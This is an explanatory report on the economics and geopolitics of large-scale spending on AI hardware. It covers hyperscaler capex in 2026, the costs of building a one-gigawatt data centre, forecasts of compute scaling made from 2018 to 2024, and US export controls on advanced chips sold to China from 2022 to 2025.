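# How large-scale spending on AI hardware disrupts the world economy and relations between states

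## What the money buys and how its effects spread

Modern artificial intelligence needs a great deal of computing capacity, or compute, both to train a model (the long calculation that sets its internal numbers) and to run it for users. The largest buyers are four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run very large data centres. In late October 2026 they expected their combined capital expenditure, or capex, for the year to be $720 billion to $740 billion. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Spending on that scale affects national growth figures, memory chip prices, bond markets and relations between governments.

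### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre is a building full of networked computers. Before the AI boom, one might have covered 100,000 to 300,000 square feet in a city, according to Fortune (2026). An AI site can cover millions of square feet on hundreds or thousands of acres and draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, or even a gigawatt (a billion watts). For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI puts peak demand at 7 gigawatts for New Zealand and about 31 for New York State.

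Most of that power goes to AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, an American firm, dominates the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells a rival line, Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon designs Trainium chips, and Broadcom helps other companies develop custom chips. These firms leave most of the manufacturing to one company, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

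Each accelerator sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They make it in the same factories as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more of one can mean making less of the other.

China has a partial supply chain of its own, with Huawei as the main designer and SMIC as the main manufacturer. Its weak point is memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reported that no unit of Huawei's large CloudMatrix 384 system had yet been built entirely from Chinese components, and that Huawei was drawing down a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

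Nvidia's recent systems pack 72 accelerators into one rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. Switches and cables, many of them from Nvidia, Broadcom and Arista, connect thousands of racks so they can work on a single task. Transformers, backup batteries and cooling equipment surround the racks. Where the grid cannot supply enough power, developers also buy gas turbines, mainly from GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan.

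### The bill for one gigawatt

In late 2025 the broker Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $35 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com account of Bernstein's note, gives the percentage shares below. The dollar amounts are those shares of the $35 billion total.

| Component | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
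| Accelerators (GPUs) | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| General-purpose processors (CPUs) | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | close to one-third | $11–12 billion |
| Everything else | about a tenth | about $4 billion |

The mechanical and electrical line includes generators and turbines at about 6% of the total, transformers at 5% and uninterruptible power supplies at 4%. "Everything else" is probably mostly land and the building itself. Bernstein estimates that each rack costs $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. The named hardware accounts for nearly all of the $3.4 million. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or about 430,000 accelerators.

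Memory is not listed separately because the accelerator's price includes HBM. Bernstein also calculated that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29% of the whole bill, or $10 billion per gigawatt, while chip manufacturers, memory makers and the makers of chip-making tools each get only 3–4%, a little over $1 billion. Transformers are also a small item, at under $2 billion. But the site cannot run if any of these is missing, and a developer with tens of billions committed will pay well over the usual price for a missing part. This is one reason heavy AI spending can push up the price of goods that account for little of that spending.

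Other estimates run higher. Nvidia has said $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein took to refer to later, more expensive generations of chips. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Its figure is for a gigawatt of server power, and the whole site draws more than that because of cooling and electrical losses.

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), published for the bank Goldman Sachs, uses assumptions that give almost the same figure. It assumes a chip from Nvidia's Rubin generation that draws 3,000 watts and costs $80,500, including its share of the server. A gigawatt then powers about 333,000 chips, which cost $26.8 billion. The data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, which adds $15 billion. New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, which adds $3 billion once a fifth more power is included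 for cooling and losses. The total is just under $45 billion. A range of $35–45 billion per gigawatt is therefore a fair working figure for the hardware of 2025 and 2026, provided one checks what each estimate counts as a gigawatt.

Lee and Greenbaum give accelerators a useful life of four to six years, against roughly 20 for data center buildings and 25 or more for power equipment. Chips can stop being worth running before they wear out, because Nvidia releases a better generation every year. However, Lee and Greenbaum note that older Nvidia chips still rent at prices that suggest a useful life of at least five or six years, though the current shortage of capacity may explain those prices.

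In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site depends heavily on how long its computing equipment lasts. The model converts the purchase price into an equivalent yearly payment by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the cost of funds and n the years of use. The factor is about 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities, so $1 billion of servers costs about $240 million a year and $1 billion of facilities about $130 million. With electricity, upkeep and taxes, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year. This rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

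Company accounts show the same tilt towards short-lived equipment. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking. The share of Microsoft's capex that went on short-lived assets, such as processors and GPUs, rose from half to about 75% in a year. To keep that capacity, the hyperscalers will need to replace most of what they bought in 2026 by the early 2030s.

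### How much, and why the totals differ

The four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of company results. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their total for the first nine months of the year was more than $515 billion.

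A company's capex for a single quarter can have more than one correct total. 鲍 put Amazon's at $75.9 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, while Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* gave more than $77 billion. Fitzgerald's figure is higher because he adds finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The lowest figure is probably net of asset sales and incentives. Amazon (2026) makes the same deduction in its results release when it calculates free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex.

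Sources differ on which year Microsoft's $170 billion spending forecast covers. Fitzgerald assigns it to 2026, but udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, at one point assigns it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Fitzgerald's date fits the other figures better. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter and expected to spend over $50 billion in the December quarter. A fiscal-year total of $170 billion would leave less than $75 billion for the next two quarters combined, when its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected spending to grow faster.

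Wider estimates include more companies or try to isolate AI spending. The market researcher TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) and arrives at $957 billion for 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates worldwide AI investment from all sources.

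| Source | What it counts | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | All capex of four US firms, from their own forecasts | $720–740 billion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | AI chips, data centres and power, inferred from expected Nvidia sales | $765 billion |
| Analysts' consensus, cited by Goldman Sachs | All capex of US hyperscalers | $794 billion |
| TrendForce | All capex of nine US and Chinese firms | $957 billion |
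| Goldman Sachs | AI-related investment worldwide | about $1 trillion, of which $581 billion in the US |

Goldman Sachs' economists start from hyperscalers' capital spending and subtract what the same firms spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They add spending by private AI companies and by firms outside the United States, remove finance leases where they can, and then divide the total among countries according to where companies have announced projects. By this method, the usual hyperscaler figure understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates American AI investment by about the same amount.

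The subtraction matters because hyperscalers buy other things too. Amazon's $220 billion spending forecast for 2026 covers robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Goldman Sachs concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, but two cross-checks, one using suppliers' profits and the other using government investment and trade data, also gave totals near $1 trillion. It estimates that AI investment equals 1.8% of American GDP and 0.9% of world GDP in 2026.

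None of these totals measures physical capacity. When a shortage raises memory prices, a company can spend more without installing more chips. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast in July partly because of higher memory prices.

### Plans for 2027 in late October

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon reported their results on 28 and 29 October, before the worst of that autumn's fall in AI shares. All three expected spending to keep rising in 2027, though Microsoft's guidance extended only to the middle of that year. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected capex to "increase significantly" and promised details with its next results. The udn report put Alphabet's 2027 spending above $300 billion, but the finance chief's statement, as quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, contains no number.

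Fitzgerald thought the four firms would probably spend a combined $1 trillion. TrendForce forecast that the nine firms it tracks would spend over $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60%, after earlier expecting a 50% rise. Some of this spending was already hard to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering equipment, inventory and energy over several years.

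### First-order and second-order effects

First-order effects come from the purchase itself. When Amazon orders accelerators, Nvidia earns revenue, TSMC increases production and electricians in Texas find work. Second-order effects come from how others respond to the spending, and they can affect people who neither bought nor sold anything.

On 28 October 2026, Microsoft reported capital spending almost $5 billion below its forecast because outside suppliers of computing capacity had delivered late. It said that it had not changed its overall spending plans, and its cloud revenue had grown 48% in a year. Even so, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5% that evening. Both are neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI accelerators, usually bought with borrowed money. Investors were already uneasy about rising interest rates. A lower share price makes it more expensive for such a firm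 to raise money, which can delay its next data centre.

The effects of AI hardware spending spread through five main channels. The most direct is demand and trade. Construction and equipment orders raise output wherever the work takes place, so an American data centre full of chips made in Taiwan adds to both American investment and American imports. American output therefore rises by less than the total spent, and part of the spending shows up as exports from Taiwan and South Korea.

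AI spending also affects the rest of the economy by raising the price of scarce inputs. Factories that make memory chips and turbines take years to expand. Until they do, AI buyers outbid others for the existing supply, and phone makers or electricity customers pay more. The shortages that began in late 2025 followed this pattern.

The spending also affects the economy through credit and share prices. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. With less cash of their own, they depend more on lenders and shareholders to fund the build-out. Some suppliers also invest in or lend to customers that then buy from them, a practice called circular financing. Because of these ties, a loss at one firm can spread to its suppliers and creditors.

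Governments also respond. The United States and its allies try to limit China's access to compute through export controls, which restrict the chips and chip-making tools that companies may sell to certain countries. Other states run sovereign AI programmes, which aim to place compute on their own territory or under their own control. Both policies change where factories and data centres are built, and rivals then adjust.

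Finally, the spending can affect the pace of AI development. More compute lets developers train larger models and run more experiments, which may shorten timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The size of this effect depends partly on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Such progress does not necessarily reduce spending. Lee and Greenbaum argue that if customers respond to cheaper compute by using more of it, their total spending stays about the same.

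The channels also affect one another. Lee and Greenbaum describe how a shortage of transformers or grid connections can become a financial problem. If data centres open late, the expected revenue arrives late too, which can lead investors to doubt the demand and companies to postpone projects they could otherwise have built. In May 2026 they judged that the industry was still closer to ordinary delay than to this spiral, "though the buffer is not wide."

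## 2018 to 2024: forecasts of how large the spending could become

Until 2022, most forecasters of AI spending asked how soon cost would stop AI models from growing. Funding became easier to get after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and forecasters began asking whether revenue from customers would ever cover the spending, and whether power grids and chip factories could keep up.

### The 2018 trend and its price

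OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computing had gone into well-known AI systems. It measured this in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, took about 1,900. That is a 300,000-fold increase, or about 18 doublings in a little over five years, and OpenAI's line of best fit gave one doubling every 3.4 months. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that is only one or two doublings out of 18.

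Chips had improved over those years, but OpenAI thought the trend came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so it largely reflected rising spending. OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and it expected cost to limit growth eventually, though perhaps not for several years. The world was already spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Companies also used most of their AI compute to run models for users, which could justify buying many more chips than training alone.

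If this trend continued and hardware prices stayed fixed, the cost of the largest run would rise from $10 million to $200 billion in about four years. That 20,000-fold increase is about 14.3 doublings, which would take about 49 months at 3.4 months each.

### Why cost looked like the end of the trend

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) started from $10 million, his estimate of the spending on AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments. He set the upper limit at $200 billion, which was 1% of American GDP and roughly the share he gave for the Manhattan Project at its peak. For a private company, he set the limit at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year.

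He also accounted for falling hardware prices. By his figures, compute per run rose tenfold about every 0.97 years. This assumes a doubling time of 3.5 months, from OpenAI's original wording as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). The price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, reaching the private ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government ceiling in 5 to 6.

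Carey's footnotes contain a small error. He finds that each tenfold rise in compute takes 0.97 years, but then uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year. The correct number is 1/0.97, or 1.03. At that rate, the $200 billion run would come after about 4.5 to 5.5 years and the $20 billion run after 3.5 to 4.2, which hardly changes his conclusion.

Carey considered two ways the trend could last longer. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, bringing the outer limit to about ten. For the trend to continue beyond that, the economy would have to grow tenfold a year. He thought this could happen only if very powerful AI produced enormous economic gains, which would also justify the investment. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had testified to Congress that he expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called that a bold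 prediction because he expected private firms to have dropped out by then.

In AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel suggested that fast-growing compute might show that AI progress was getting more expensive. He compared AI with drug development, where progress stayed steady while research spending grew exponentially.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included developers' willingness to spend in a 2020 draft report forecasting when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then rise towards 1% of GDP. Carey had used the same ceiling, but Cotra expected developers to take well over a decade to reach it. Her forecast also depended on cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress.

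By January 2022, the cost of following OpenAI's trend line had become much larger. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated it using Google's rental rates for TPUs, which came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost around $1.65 million at that rate. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth, but they chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem.

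Continuing the line at fixed prices, they found that the largest training run would cost:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's GDP |
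| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of the run would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. Cheaper hardware makes so little difference because the amount of compute used doubles every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, and thought it might already have broken.

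There was some evidence for that. By Lohn and Musser's own figures, the largest training run would have needed 20,000 petaflop/s-days to be on trend when GPT-3 appeared, more than five times what GPT-3 used. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the size of the largest run had less than doubled in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

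Lohn and Musser named two other limits, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors, since data traffic between them causes jams. They estimated that about 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year, assuming that data centres took 37% of Nvidia's chips because they brought in 37% of its revenue. This estimate is much too high, because data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) cites reported Nvidia shipments of only 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022. Lohn and Musser said their figure was probably too high and did not need to be precise. They were right, because on a trend this steep a tenfold error moves the date of a shortage by only about 11 months.

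They concluded that governments should put more effort into training and attracting researchers, and less into outspending rivals on compute. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still said that demand for the largest models appeared to be slowing.

The forecasters based their ceilings partly on what the United States had spent on Apollo, but they disagreed about the amount. Carey put NASA's peak budget at about 0.5% of GDP, from $4.5 billion of spending in an $815 billion economy. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 0.4% for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. Carey's figure is the easiest to check, and it suggests that Lohn and Musser's was about four times too high.

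### The accelerator shortage of 2023

ChatGPT showed that many people wanted to use language models, and technology companies and start-ups rushed to buy the chips that run them. Nvidia's H100 was the most sought-after chip and became a standard unit for measuring AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, up 42% on 2022. By Aschenbrenner's figures, its data-centre revenue rose much faster, from an annual rate of about $14 billion to about $90 billion in roughly a year. The periods do not match exactly, but the gap suggests that buyers were choosing more expensive chips as well as buying more of them.

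The GPU shortage peaked in late 2023. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, later recalled start-ups calling investors, "anyone that would talk to them", for help getting GPUs.

TSMC had plenty of capacity to make the processors. Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s, the top of the range expected for 2024, would use only about 5% of the relevant production line's output. The main bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In December 2023, TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month, and it planned to more than double that within a year. New packaging plants needed specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

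High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, and manufacturers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. They expected to produce two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but much of the increase would come from making less ordinary memory.

By June 2024 Cahn reported that most people he spoke to could get GPUs with reasonable waiting times. He expected another shortage when Nvidia's next chip, the B100, arrived.

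### Cahn's revenue calculation

Cahn doubted that the buyers would earn their money back. In September 2023, near the height of the shortage, Cahn (2023), in *AI’s $200B Question*, argued that the industry was building too much capacity. His calculation had two steps:

- Nvidia was heading for $50 billion a year in GPU sales. Each dollar of GPUs needs about another dollar for energy and the rest of the data centre, which brings the cost to $100 billion.
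- The business using the GPUs needs a 50% margin, so it has to earn $200 billion from customers.

Cahn's $200 billion figure left out any profit for the cloud companies in between. He compared it with deliberately generous revenue guesses: $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and $1 billion for OpenAI. These total $71 billion, leaving a gap of more than $125 billion.

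In June 2024, *AI's $600B Question* (Cahn, 2024) repeated the calculation. Nvidia's expected sales had tripled, so the required revenue was now $600 billion and the gap about $500 billion. OpenAI's revenue had reached $3.4 billion, and Cahn knew of only a handful of start-ups approaching $100 million.

The $200 billion is what one year's GPUs must earn over their whole lives, while the $71 billion is revenue for a single year. If the chips last five years, the first year's purchases need to earn only $40 billion a year. The two figures become comparable once companies have bought chips at the same rate for five years. Cahn's calculation therefore estimates the annual revenue that customers must eventually provide if spending continues, but it is a poor measure of losses in the first year. It also depends on how long a chip stays useful, which was still disputed in 2026.

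Some readers replied that railways were also built before the traffic that paid for them. Cahn partly agreed, since cheap compute would help new companies, but he saw two differences. A railway between two cities has few competitors and can set its prices, while many firms rent out nearly identical GPUs by the hour. GPUs also become obsolete within a few years, unlike railways. The B100 was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, which would reduce the value of every H100 already installed. He expected investors to bear most of the losses.

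### Trillion-dollar plans

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, for a plan to expand the world's capacity to make chips. The plan could require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. That figure came from unnamed sources, with no published calculation to support it, and many people mocked it. $7 trillion was seven times OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the world's annual hardware spending.

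Aschenbrenner thought it less absurd. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. The essay *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* contains the two forecasts combined below. The first is for the largest single training cluster, a group of chips working on one model, and the second is for all AI investment worldwide.

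| Year | Chips in largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Its power | World AI investment in the year | Power for all AI, as share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
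| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

The first forecast, which Aschenbrenner presented as rough arithmetic, starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He treated the cluster as equivalent to 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each and doubled the result to cover everything else, which gives $500 million. He then assumed that clusters would grow about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years, much more slowly than OpenAI's 2018 trend. If compute per dollar stayed constant, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner reached $1 trillion by assuming that compute per dollar would improve about 35% a year. That rate gives about $450 billion if applied over the full eight years, or about $830 billion if the improvement starts only in 2024.

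He assumed that total investment would double every year. Filling in the missing years puts spending from 2024 to 2030 at about $16 trillion, more than twice the reported Altman plan. As support, he cited AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market by 2027, which implied more than $700 billion of AI spending once buildings and power are included.

Like Cahn, Aschenbrenner knew that customers would have to pay for the spending, but he expected that they would. OpenAI's annual revenue rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months, and each tenfold increase in investment had so far seemed to earn its money back. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that alone would bring in about $140 billion a year. In the longer term, his case depended on AI that could do the work of office staff, whose wages worldwide come to tens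 of trillions of dollars a year. If AI did not get that far, there would be little revenue to pay for the spending in the later rows of the table.

He also argued that spending of this size had precedents. In the 1840s, British investors put a total of about 40% of a year's GDP into railways. The same share of American GDP would be roughly $11 trillion over a decade. The $1 trillion a year he forecast by 2027 would be about 3% of American GDP.

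Aschenbrenner expected electric power to be the tightest physical limit. American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He proposed using natural gas, and estimated that about 1,200 new wells could supply the 100-gigawatt cluster and that the power plants would cost around $100 billion. He thought building enough turbines would be harder, but wrote that "it seems doable". He blamed climate commitments and slow permits for most of the difficulty.

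The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, had already forecast that developers could reach about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4 without trillion-dollar clusters. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. CNAS thought companies the size of today's largest technology firms could fund this growth without government help. Carey, by contrast, had expected private firms to be the first to run out of money.

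### Epoch AI's four limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. That growth would lead to a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated how large a run supply would allow, but not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (operations) |
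|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for training | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and training would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

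To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 of these, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

Aschenbrenner estimated that a 2030 cluster would need 100 gigawatts, although he, like Epoch AI, assumed growth of about 10,000-fold from GPT-4. Most of the difference between their power estimates comes from Epoch AI's factor of 24, which accounts for more efficient chips and longer training runs. Aschenbrenner allowed almost nothing for more efficient chips, and he counted the size of the cluster, so a longer training run would not reduce his figure.

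The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one laboratory could obtain a fifth of world output, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. Epoch AI expected production to grow 30% to 100% a year, still limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. By its middle estimate, there would be enough chips for a run more than four times larger than the trend required.

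The largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Under the usual rule for efficient training, model size should grow in proportion to data, so 30 times the data supports a model 30 times larger and 900 times the compute, which falls short of the 2030 target. Images, video and audio might triple the supply of data, and text written by AI models could extend it further.

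A model learns from data in batches, and each batch must finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets developers use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these bring little benefit. Latency, the minimum time each batch takes, therefore limits how much training fits into a given period, though this limit was well above the 2030 target.

Epoch AI concluded that the training run was probably feasible and that power would become a limit first, followed by chips. It estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, even if AI developers paid for all the new power plants themselves. Delays were a bigger obstacle than cost because money could not easily shorten them. New transmission lines took about ten years, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore did not assume that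 developers could expand the power supply faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, it again judged that the trends could continue to the end of the decade, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

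## October 2022 to 2026: the United States and China compete over chips

Epoch AI's four limits concerned what the world could supply by 2030. Since October 2022, Chinese developers had also faced US restrictions on which chips they could buy.

### How private spending became a matter of national power

Companies buy most AI computing for commercial reasons, but the chips that train a chatbot can also train a model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

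The United States could restrict China's access to advanced chips because few companies make these chips or the machines that produce them, and nearly all are American or based in friendly countries. Most also rely on American software, parts or machines. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with such technology, so it can stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

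### The controls of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. BIS later said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

A finished chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds at once. The first was a score of 4,800 for calculating speed, which BIS worked out by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it was working on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, because it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A separate control covered less capable chips if the buyer wanted them for a large supercomputer.

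For factories, BIS set the limits by what the factory made. American firms needed a licence to supply a Chinese plant producing any of these:

- processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or with three-dimensional transistors;
- flash memory with 128 layers or more;
- ordinary working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or finer.

BIS later replaced the DRAM limit with criteria that include memory cell area, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). American citizens and residents also needed licences to help run such plants.

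Chipmaking tools mattered because a ban on chips alone would have left China free to make its own. The Dutch government had not let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Older machines can print comparably fine circuits by exposing each layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer chips work. The machines also need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a restriction can hurt a factory long after it has bought them.

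Japan and the Netherlands added their own export controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. That August, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which showed that a Chinese factory could use older equipment to make chips well past the 14-nanometre threshold.

### Revisions from 2023 to January 2025

Nvidia responded to the first rules with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. Because of this slower speed, Chinese companies could lawfully buy them for about a year.

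In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and restricted any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP, the same product of speed and bit length) of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, it also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Some chips between the limits needed only advance notice to BIS.

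| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rules | Under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed until April 2025 |

Nvidia designed the H20 around the new limits. They covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and smaller chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when a model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every word fragment the model produces. The TPP limit therefore restricted training models more than using them.

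In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory as well. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

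An intermediary ordered large numbers of processors from TSMC, which made them without knowing they would end up in Huawei's accelerators. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out the checks that chip factories and packagers must make on their customers.

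The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted the export of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that the rule would burden companies and offend countries in the middle group.

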